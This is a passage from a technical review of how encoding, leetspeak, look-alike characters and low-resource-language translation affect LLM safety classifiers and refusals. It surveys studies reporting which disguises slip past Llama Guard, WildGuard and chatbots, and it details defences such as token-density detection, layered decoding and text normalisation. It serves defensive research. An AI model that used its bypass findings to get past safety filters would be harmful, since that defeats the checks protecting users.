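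Later models depend less on having seen a particular cipher before. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's success rate at decoding Caesar texts exactly rose from 66% to 90% when it was given a single example. On Atbash, a rarer cipher that swaps a with z, b with y and so on, GPT-4o did much worse than o4-mini, a smaller model that reasons before it answers. Ciphers are difficult partly because they use more tokens, according to the paper. A Caesar text takes about 2.5 times as many tokens as plain English, and a text in Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five, takes nearly eight times as many.

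Working step by step helps with unfamiliar cipher shifts. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded a shift of 6 after writing out what each letter stood for. When it encoded a text without this step, it got the answer wrong. Many safety classifiers output their verdict as the first word, so they can't write out the steps beforehand. This probably puts them at a disadvantage even compared with a main model of the same size.

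CipherChat (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that GPT-4 could hold conversations in cipher, which its safety training did not cover.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested small models and classifiers on the same 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They put the requests into 19 forms, each with a note naming the encoding. Llama-3.1-8B restored none of the texts in 12 of the forms, and Mistral-7B restored none in 14. The researchers used these two models as stand-ins for the safety classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which come from the same families but only give verdicts, so they can't be asked to decode text.

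| Form of the 100 harmful requests | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 99 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Base64, binary, Morse code, Caesar shifts of 3 and 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |

The classifiers fairly clearly depend on each word's usual tokens. They still catch most requests when the words are in reverse order, which keeps those tokens intact, but catch none when the letters are reversed, which removes them. Neither classifier is lenient in general, since they blocked 23 and 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain English.

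It is unclear whether the classifiers couldn't read the ciphers or read them and didn't react. Zhang and colleagues examined the classifiers' internal activity but found no measurement they trusted for ciphers. The classifiers probably couldn't read the ciphers that the related general model couldn't decode at all. Both classifiers are small and open, so their zero scores may not apply to the larger systems that protect commercial chatbots.

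### Counting characters per token

A system can detect encoded text without being able to decode it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes doing this with the tokeniser alone, since encoded text breaks into shorter tokens than ordinary English. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens. After a Caesar shift of 3, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens.

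characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

The average falls from 613/128 = 4.8 to 613/294 = 2.1. The method flags any text whose average is below a threshold. It needs no training and adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise the text anyway.

To find the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections, with subjects ranging from a video game to ethical dilemmas. They encoded every prompt in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar shift of 3, reversed text and leetspeak. Together with the originals, that made about 120,000 texts. They then measured how well one threshold per tokeniser separated plain from encoded text:

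| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four | Accuracy, all five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

They scored each threshold on the same texts they had used to choose it. This inflates the measured accuracy very little, since a single number can hardly overfit 120,000 texts. The pattern of errors matters more. With any one tokeniser, accuracy is identical for four quite different encodings, which suggests that most of the errors are on the plain prompts shared by all four comparisons. Plain prompts make up half of each comparison, so an error rate of 0.4% for GPT-4o's tokeniser would mean that the method flags about 0.8% of ordinary English prompts. That is about eight times the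 0.1% limit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so the method is too imprecise to block requests by itself, but it can select texts for closer inspection using very little compute.

The more common way to spot odd text is to measure its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. In the paper's comparison with three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but combining it with the number of characters per token did.

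According to the paper, the method works on texts as short as about three tokens. This matters when a request is mostly plain English with one encoded phrase, because the plain English raises the average for the whole text. The paper proposes sliding a five-token window along the text and checking each stretch separately. It gives an example of this but no error rate. A window that short would presumably also flag some unusual surnames and product codes.

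### Detect, decode, classify

The token count says nothing about whether a text is harmful. For that, the system has to recover the meaning, and a defender can build the check in five steps:

1. **Detect.** Look for long unbroken runs of Base64 characters, strings of zeros and ones, passages with few characters per token, and sentences that mention an encoding.
2. **Decode.** Try every decoder that fits and keep the results that are readable text.
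3. **Classify.** Score the original request, then score it again with the decoded passage in place, so that the classifier sees the passage in context. Block the request if either score crosses the threshold.
4. **Repeat.** Run the same steps on the decoded text, up to a fixed depth.
5. **Decide what to do with the rest.** Set a rule for text that looks encoded but won't decode, or that is still encoded at the maximum depth.

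The fourth step is necessary because people can encode a text twice. "Hi!" becomes "SGkh", and "SGkh" becomes "U0draA==". A system that decodes only once would pass "SGkh" to the classifier, which would not flag it. For this reason, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents, recommends decoding layer by layer and reviewing the restored text. The fixed depth limits the amount of computation. Each layer of Base64 makes a text a third longer, so ten layers make it about 18 times as long. Few legitimate users need more than one or two layers.

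Decoding requests before classifying them can greatly improve detection. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested a fast classifier built on a language model with only 33 million parameters. It flagged 7 of 100 harmful requests written in Base64, and all 100 after software decoded them. The extra processing took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request.

Decoding ciphers takes more guesswork than decoding Base64. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard. The layer first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it runs a language detector and sends Zulu text to a translation service. If the text isn't Zulu, the layer tries every Caesar shift and keeps the version that the detector recognises as English. Choosing one version before classifying limits false positives. If a system sent all 25 shifted versions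 to a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of texts, and the errors were independent, it would block about 2.5% of harmless requests.

The researchers tested ten jailbreak techniques, each applied to 1,879 harmful requests. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7% of the resulting prompts, and the decoding layer added 18.6 percentage points. Only three of the ten techniques were disguises that the layer could undo, so it could have added at most 30 points. Additional training on jailbreaks helped more. After it, Llama Guard blocked 91.7% without decoding and 92.1% with it. On this evidence, a decoder is most useful in front of a classifier that the defender can't retrain.

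Yang and colleagues had written their decoders for the three disguises in that test. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that a decoding step stops the encodings it was written for but can miss others. Testers should therefore hold back some encodings from the decoder's developers.

### Text that will not decode

When the decoders can't read some of the text, a system can let the request through, block it, ask the user to rephrase, or consult a stronger model. The risk depends on whether the main model can read that text. If it can't, it has no harmful request to answer, unless an agent's tools decrypt the text.

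The system can use a model as capable as the main one to rewrite the passage in plain English, then classify the result. This takes a lot of computation, but few requests should get this far. GPT-4's invented sentence about being silent shows that the decoded text needs checking. For a known cipher, software can encode that text again and compare it with the original passage. If the system can't decode the passage, a general chatbot can reasonably let it through and rely on a check of the chatbot's reply. A library's enquiry service, which has little reason to accept encoded text, can ask the user to rephrase.

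### Harmless text that looks encoded

A Base64 detection rule that is too loose flags ordinary English. The rule printed in *Reflex-Guard* matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which nearly every English sentence contains. The lowercase word "book", for example, is valid Base64 that decodes to the letter n, an unprintable byte and a dollar sign. A decoder that replaced "book" with that result would damage a clear question. A sensible rule requires a longer run of characters and accepts the decoded version only if it is readable text. The harmless requests that Ahmed and colleagues used were ordinary questions and instructions, so their test doesn't show how the rule behaves on material full of genuine Base64.

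File attachments are the most common material of that kind. Their Base64 decodes correctly, but into a picture or document instead of a sentence. The first few bytes usually show the file type. A PNG image, for example, always begins with "iVBORw0KGgo" in Base64. The system can use these bytes to send the file to whatever checks it has for images and documents, which still need to read any text inside.

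Cryptographic keys and checksums are harder to sort, because they are random by design and look like text that could not be decoded. A rule that blocks everything undecodable would stop programmers from asking about their own configuration files. Program code may also have few characters per token because of its brackets, symbols and abbreviated names. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test code, keys or attachments, so anyone who adopts their thresholds should first measure how often those thresholds flag such text.

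The method failed when tested on Chinese and Arabic. Both languages average few characters per token even in ordinary writing, so their averages overlap with those of encoded English. The suggested remedy is to add a second tokeniser, the one from GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, none of which is readable by itself. For example, it splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character on its own. The lengths of the separately decoded tokens therefore add up to more than the length of the text, whereas for English or Base64 the two are equal. A system can use this difference to exempt Chinese and Arabic from the threshold.

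That remedy depends on the script, so it would not protect languages written in plain Latin letters. The second tokeniser would not distinguish Zulu from English, but Zulu words break into more pieces than English ones. Some ordinary Zulu messages might therefore fall below the threshold, and a system that blocked them would be refusing people because of their language.

Training examples can teach a classifier not to treat an encoding as suspicious in itself. The matched pairs in *SingGuard-NSFA* include encoded requests. The harmless examples include a request to decode a Base64 message that reads "Hello World" and a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses. A classifier that blocks every mention of an encoding misclassifies both.

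## Leetspeak, look-alike letters and split words

People can easily read "l1brary" as "library", and large language models usually can too. But the digit breaks up the word's usual token, so a classifier that learned from ordinary spelling may score the two spellings quite differently. Four kinds of change have this effect: digits in place of letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, and spaces or punctuation inside a word.

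Engineers deal with them through normalisation, which turns variant spellings and characters into one standard form before the classifier scores the text. The usual first step is NFKC, a standard procedure that merges variant forms of the same character. It repairs only the first of these five words:

| Text | What differs from "library" | After NFKC | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ | wide letters, used in East Asian text | library | NFKC |
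| librаry | the "а" is Cyrillic | unchanged | a table of look-alike characters |
| lib[zero-width space]rary | an invisible character, shown here in brackets | unchanged | deleting invisible characters |
| l1brary | a digit replaces a letter | unchanged | a table of digit readings, plus a dictionary or language model |
| l-i-b-r-a-r-y | hyphens between the letters | unchanged | rejoining single letters |

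### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on computers, gives every character its own number. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) explains that the normalization form NFKC replaces characters that differ only in form, such as wide letters, superscripts and the joined "ﬁ" of printed books, with their plain equivalents. NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" it looks like, because the two are separate letters from different alphabets. It also never changes the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard, so leetspeak passes through unchanged.

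Even this first step can damage a text. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, and the Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections for linguists, adopts NFKC anyway but suggests recording the original characters as well. A safety system can also keep both versions, giving the classifier a normalised copy and the main model the user's original text.

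Defenders also need to know how their tokenisers normalise text. According to *TokSuite* (2025), some tokenisers apply NFKC, some apply milder normalisation, and some apply none. If the classifier and the main model use different tokenisers, the same request may reach them as different text.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a table of look-alikes that links each character to a standard counterpart, for example the Cyrillic "с" to the Latin "c". To reduce a string to a "skeleton", software splits accented letters into letter and accent, drops invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its counterpart from the table, and splits accents off again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, as with "paypal" and "pаypаl", the second of which contains two Cyrillic letters.

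The table is designed to compare strings by appearance and is poor at recovering the intended words. It treats the digit 1 as a lower-case L, so it turns "l1brary" into "llbrary". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found 31 characters that the table and NFKC convert to different letters or digits. One is the long s of old printing. NFKC turns "teſt" into "test", while the table turns it into "teft". The developer recommends running NFKC first, after which only about 600 of the table's roughly 6,565 entries still matter for spotting imitations of Latin letters.

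*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, applies its look-alike table first. It then standardises quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses extra spaces. Either order can work, because the order matters only for characters that both steps would change, and a developer can leave those out of the table. Removing accents is riskier outside English, since in Polish it turns "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard).

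*DeBERTa-ConPara* also found that normalisation helps when the detector is in use but hurts when developers apply it to the training data, because it erases the altered examples the detector could have learned from. The same should hold for a safety classifier, which will receive some characters that no normalisation table covers.

### Reading leetspeak back

Leetspeak is harder to undo because some digits have more than one reading. A "1" can be an I or an L. If a text contains k characters with two readings each, it has 2^k possible originals:

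| Ambiguous characters (k) | Candidates (2^k) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Software can avoid most of this growth by treating each word separately. Ten words, each with two characters that could be read two ways, have over a million combined readings but only 10 × 4 = 40 individual readings. The software can then discard most of these by checking them against a dictionary. For "l1brary", it keeps "library" and rejects "llbrary".

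A dictionary can't always identify the original word. In "The library is next to the town ha1l", the altered word could be "hail" or "hall", and only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer meant. A language model can choose by comparing how probable each version of the sentence is. To save computation, the system can call the model only when more than one possible reading is a real word. The characters-per-token count that Zychlinski and Kainan proposed can help find heavily altered passages.

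Some systems use a fixed table instead of choosing between possible letters. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a detector of abuse in game chat that always replaces "1" with "i". This restores "l1brary" but turns "1ibrary" into "iibrary" and "town ha1l" into "town hail". A fixed table may be good enough for short insults in a game, where the same few spellings recur.

Other writing systems need their own rules for disguised text. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tests language models on recovering the original of a disguised Korean text, and scores this separately from recognising abuse. Testers of English systems could also score the two separately, since a wrong verdict may come from a bad reconstruction or a bad classifier.

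### Rejoining split words

A simple rule for split words joins any run of single letters, which turns "l i b r a r y" back into "library". If the writer has spaced out a whole sentence, the rule also removes the boundaries between words, so "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here". The rule also joins letters that were meant to be separate. Changing "J R R Tolkien" to "JRR Tolkien" is harmless, but a list of answers such as "A B A D" would become "ABAD", which could be mistaken for a word.

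A developer can make the tokeniser less sensitive to split words. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a Meta safety system whose jailbreak detector, PromptGuard 2, has a tokeniser designed to cope with fragmented tokens and manipulated spaces.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much normalisation helps a real safety classifier. Theirs is a small Polish model that gives each text five verdicts, one each for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 test prompts in several ways and counted how many verdicts changed, first without normalisation and then with it:

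| Change to the text | Verdicts changed, no normalisation | Verdicts changed, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |

The classifier was trained on look-alikes and leetspeak but, judging by the paper's list of training alterations, not on inserted spaces or repeated letters. That may be why the last two did more damage. The repair rates are probably inflated, because the same team wrote both the alterations and the software that reverses them. Górski and colleagues call this a partly closed loop and don't claim that the defence would hold against someone who adapts to it. Almost all the prompts were harmful, so the test can't measure how often normalisation makes the classifier block innocent text.

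### Understanding a text and acting on it

Small models often can't read leetspeak. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave 300 harmful requests to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, in plain English and in six altered forms. A language model sorted the answers into four groups, the smallest of which, answers too garbled or incomplete to classify, never exceeded 1% for these forms:

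| Form | Harmful help | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |

Models helped less often with requests in leetspeak mostly because they failed to understand them, as with encoded requests in SORRY-Bench. Of the 343 cases in which a model had helped with the plain request, the model failed to understand the leetspeak version in 242 and gave a safe response in only 67. Mistral 7B, for example, took "573p-by-573p" (step-by-step) for the size of a picture, 573 by 573 pixels.

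The paired results also give a rough estimate of how often each disguise works when the plain request fails. The plain request did not produce harmful help in 1,157 cases. Of these, the leetspeak version produced it in 10 (0.9%), the version with invisible characters in 18 (1.6%), and the version with look-alike letters in 46 (4.0%). Some of these results may be due to chance, because Maddula sent each prompt to each model only once.

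The study also doesn't isolate the effect of each form. The leetspeak and look-alike prompts contained emojis, and the prompts with invisible characters were phrased as questions. One model, Mistral 7B, gave 85% of all the harmful answers. Maddula adds that the automated judge reported failures to understand more often than a human checker did, so 36.5% may be too high. The study had no harmless prompts in the same forms, so it can't show whether the failures come from poor reading in general or from something specific to harmful requests.

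Larger models read leetspeak easily, but they don't necessarily follow instructions written in it. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, put a leetspeak instruction in a code comment, a note for human readers, and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 to analyse the code 100 times each. In all 300 runs, the models explained the leetspeak and neither refused nor produced steps or code to carry out the instruction.

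None of the models refused. They had been asked to explain the text and did so, so the zero doesn't show that any safety training recognised leetspeak. Schwarz thinks the analysis task probably kept them from acting on it. A companion test supports this, using a harmless Base64-encoded instruction to tell the user about the risks of wheat beer. The three models went beyond decoding in 8 to 35 of 100 runs when the prompt presented the instruction as a riddle to decode, but never when it was presented as part of a code analysis.

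In another of Schwarz's tests, the prompt asked directly for a fraudulent email, with the key word misspelled. The models understood nearly every time and wrote the email in 77% to 99% of runs. That prompt differed from the leetspeak one in both subject and task, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of spelling. Still, a 0% result for analysis is weak evidence of how models will handle direct requests. In the terms of the earlier formula, the chance of understanding in the leetspeak test was close to 1 and the chance of harmful help was close to 0, but only for one task. A tester needs to know the chance of harmful help for requests that ask the model to act.

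There is little evidence about current commercial models. Schwarz tested three models in August and September 2025, and all three have since had successors. Maddula leaves the most capable models to future work. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise many look-alike characters but not all. None of these studies tested the separate classifiers that guard commercial chatbots. The nearest evidence is from research on detectors of AI-written text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that look-alike characters considerably reduced detection by a small model.

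### Codes, names, slang and typing errors

Ordinary writing often mixes letters and digits. A leetspeak table that reads 3 as "e", 1 as "i" and 5 as "s" would turn "Room 315" into "Room eis". Górski and colleagues therefore exempt web addresses, email addresses and numbers from their normalisation. However, the exemption for numbers also covers "1337", a common way of writing "leet". The exemptions may also not protect product codes such as T315, which combine letters and digits as leetspeak does.

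Usernames need particular care because a slightly altered one can belong to someone else. In paultendo's example, the look-alike table converts "account10", written with a decorative 1, to "accountlo". A website can reject such a spelling at registration and ask for another. A chatbot that rejected every message containing an odd username would be unusable, so it should pass the name on unchanged and give the converted copy only to the classifier.

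In slang, digits often stand for sounds. The "4" in "b4" is read as "fore", but a leetspeak table would turn "b4" into "ba". Adding common slang to the dictionary fixes the frequent cases, and a language model can work out many of the others.

Typing errors don't follow a fixed substitution table. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, can be used to test how classifiers handle them. It has 900 texts, 200 of them safe, and a second version of the set with 1 to 20 random errors in each text, including mistyped keys, swapped letters and scanning errors. Testers can use the safe texts to check whether errors alone trigger a block. Training on matched harmless examples can help here, as it does with encodings.

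Deleting every invisible character would damage text in some languages. Persian uses one to stop two letters from joining. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala also depends on an invisible character. Software can keep these characters where the script requires them and delete them inside English words.

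Look-alike tables cause a similar problem for Russian, since they would replace some letters in every ordinary sentence with Latin ones. Converting only words that mix alphabets avoids most of this damage, but it misses words like "ѕсоре", which is written entirely in Cyrillic and looks like the English "scope". A system could flag every word that looks like a word in another alphabet, but the Consortium warns that this would catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. The surrounding text is a better guide, because "ѕсоре" is suspicious in the middle of an English sentence, while a Russian word in a Russian sentence is not.

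## Low-resource languages

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095%, Zulu 0.0011% and Xhosa 0.0007%. Most researchers also list Bengali as low-resource, although more than 200 million people speak it.

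Software can't reverse a translation as cleanly as an encoding. "Umtapo wezincwadi uvula nini?" could become "When does the library open?" or "What time does the library open?", or something quite wrong.

### Why a refusal may not survive translation

Three overlapping explanations are common. The simplest is a shortage of safety examples in these languages. The survey of nearly 300 safety publications mentioned earlier found that even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, gets about a tenth as much research as English. Zulu and Twi get far less than Mandarin.

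Another explanation is tokenisation. Zulu words break into more tokens than English words do, partly because Zulu grammar changes the form of the word: "incwadi" means "book", "izincwadi" means "books" and "wezincwadi" means "of books". The fragments also appear in unrelated words, so each token carries less information. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) names early tokenisers as a major obstacle to multilingual safety and adds that newer models have better ones, so this cause should be fading. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the shortage of examples, since the same languages tend to have both problems.

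The third explanation is that a translated request may not match what the model learned to refuse, even when the model understands it. To test this, researchers examine the model's layers, each of which represents the request as a long list of numbers. They average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) builds on earlier work with a related direction. In that work, suppressing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it could make them refuse harmless ones.

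Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed such a direction for English and for four African languages, and measured how much of the English one each language keeps:

retained share = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result equals the cosine of the angle between the directions, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. A share of 100% would mean that a harmful request moves the model as far along the English direction as it does in English. Four of the twelve results for literal translations show the range:

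| Model | Language | Cosine | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Swahili | 0.46 | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Twi | 0.14 | 8.6% |
| Mistral | Hausa | −0.02 | −0.6% |
| Llama | Amharic | −0.15 | −7.4% |

Swahili in Llama was the only one of the twelve above 10%, and six were negative. In the Twi row, dividing 8.6% by 0.14 shows that the Twi direction is about 60% as long as the English one. So the model reacts differently to harmful and harmless Twi, but in a direction almost at right angles to the English one.

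How much this affects behaviour is uncertain. Oppong and colleagues studied only the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a retained share of 1% does not mean the model answered 99% of the requests. Their English direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which is not the same as separating refused requests from answered ones.

Native speakers also rewrote the translated requests to suit local culture. This made less difference than translation did. In Qwen 2.5, the retained share for Hausa fell from 1.0% to −2.2%, while the share for Amharic rose slightly.

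A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not internally distinguish it from a harmless one, or because it does not act on that distinction. To separate these two failures, Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In languages with at least moderate resources, including Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probe scored 0.85 or more, even in some conditions where the model often failed to refuse, so the information was present but the model did not act on it. In Yoruba and Zulu, the score fell towards chance in the later layers.

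As with classifiers, the two failures need different fixes. Models need more safety examples in Turkish or Swahili, but for Yoruba and Zulu they probably need to learn the language better first.

Researchers disagree about whether refusal works the same way in every language. Ifebi and colleagues cite a study that found a shared refusal direction across 14 languages, while Oppong and colleagues think this pattern breaks down in very low-resource languages. Both could be right, since they are discussing different languages.

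### The findings of 2023

Two studies from 2023 made translation well known as a jailbreak. In one, Yong, Menghini and Bach used public translation software to translate harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translating into low-resource languages raised the share of requests that got past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The share was much lower for languages with more available text. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of several low-resource languages. Scots Gaelic alone reached 43%, a result that Souly and colleagues later failed to reproduce when they measured whether the answers were useful. The 79% therefore reflects an attacker who keeps trying different languages, and is weak evidence that the answers were useful.

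Deng, Zhang and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with translations into nine other languages, for 3,150 prompts in all. They found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. MultiJail is still widely used, so its flaws affect later studies.

Marx and Dunaiski quote a harmful response rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili from Deng and colleagues and contrast it with the much lower rates of newer models. The contrast is probably unfair. Deng and colleagues tested translated requests both alone and with an added instruction meant to make the model break its rules, and their rates of around 80% for ChatGPT came from the tests with that instruction. Some of the apparent progress since then therefore comes from comparing translation plus another jailbreak with translation alone.

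### Recent studies that disagree

Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The mean conditional bypass rate, which counts only requests that the model handled safely in English, ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models.

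Migone cautions that translations tended to degenerate in the languages that look riskiest, so the ranking of languages may partly reflect bad translations. The differences between models remained under every control. However, Migone also found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of choosing the English baseline, even though their answers stayed the same.

In an invented example, model A handles 90 of 100 requests safely in English and fails on 27 of those 90 after translation, a conditional failure rate of 30%. Model B handles only 60 safely in English and fails on 15 of them after translation, or 25%, so B looks better. But suppose A also handled all of B's 60 safely in English and failed on only 12 of those 60 after translation. On these shared requests, A's rate is 20% and B's is still 25%. A looked worse only because it had also refused the harder requests in English,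 which gave it more chances to fail after translation. Such a ranking should therefore not be used to choose between two models.

The study also has a commercial background. In November 2025, Welo Data (2025), which sells multilingual training data to AI developers, announced a study of ten models and 79 languages based on 210,000 model-prompt pairs. The company's paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has the same main title as Migone's, and a conference website hosts a Welo Data (2026) press release under the file name "Fernando Migone". The two papers very likely share their data, in which case the ten models date from 2025 or earlier. A company that sells multilingual data benefits from evidence that models need more of it. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent replication would be very useful.

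In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues reported very different results. They sent every MultiJail prompt ten times to each of 61 configurations of commercial models and collected 1.9 million answers. Failure rates were mostly low, at 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude and 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, but reached 28.1% for Grok. Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English.

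The 22 reversed configurations probably represent only six or seven models, because the researchers tested most of their 16 models at four settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The 22 consist of all 16 configurations from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The reversal is real for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Grok's failure to understand prompts explains little of this difference, because only 2.2% of its answers showed any sign of misunderstanding. The GPT models often followed the traditional pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, this time including eight from GPT.

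Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes of each failure with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to know whether a pupil failed because the pupil was weak or the question was hard:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, γ is the extra difficulty of the language, and τ is any difficulty left over for that particular prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. If α is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. A τ of 1.5 for the Swahili version would lower it to 62%, even if the model handles other Swahili prompts as well as English ones.

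In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than expected from the language's overall difficulty, and in Swahili 34%, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values of τ were more common for concrete subjects such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so a single attempt per prompt is a poor basis for judging them.

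Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, show how much the answer depends on the model. They translated 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. These are the shares judged unsafe when the requests came without any other jailbreak:

| Model | English | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
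|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 33.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% | 39.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 17.0% | 44.5% | 47.5% |

The two commercial models were about as safe in Swahili as in English, while the open models were far worse. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the 70B model also did badly. Native speakers checked samples of the judge's labels in all ten languages tested except Swahili. When Atil and colleagues added known jailbreak techniques, models were often no safer in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

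Open models have since diverged in how often they give unsafe answers in these languages. In the template-based test by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to at most 0.6% of requests in each of three of them, while Olmo 32B did so for 25.8% of requests in Albanian, 7.8% in Amharic and 25.1% in Bengali.

Results for newer commercial models are mostly reassuring. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and concludes that the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has largely closed for the most advanced ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap was 0.04 percentage points. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 1.00 for safety, both in English alone and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. Since English makes up a quarter of the combined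 set, its average in the other three languages was about 0.49. The benchmark covers only three languages besides English, so its results are weak evidence about others.

### One turn or several

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using both single messages and longer conversations. With single messages from MultiJail, only DeepSeek gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Only 47 prompts passed the translation quality check, so the Zulu figure represents about eight replies. Language affected how often models gave irrelevant replies, but Marx and Dunaiski found no significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones.

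Multi-turn conversations succeeded much more often, including in English, where the rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6%. The number of turns therefore explains this paper's high percentages, but not a gap between languages. Several low-resource languages were less effective than English as an attack, apparently because the models received garbled text.

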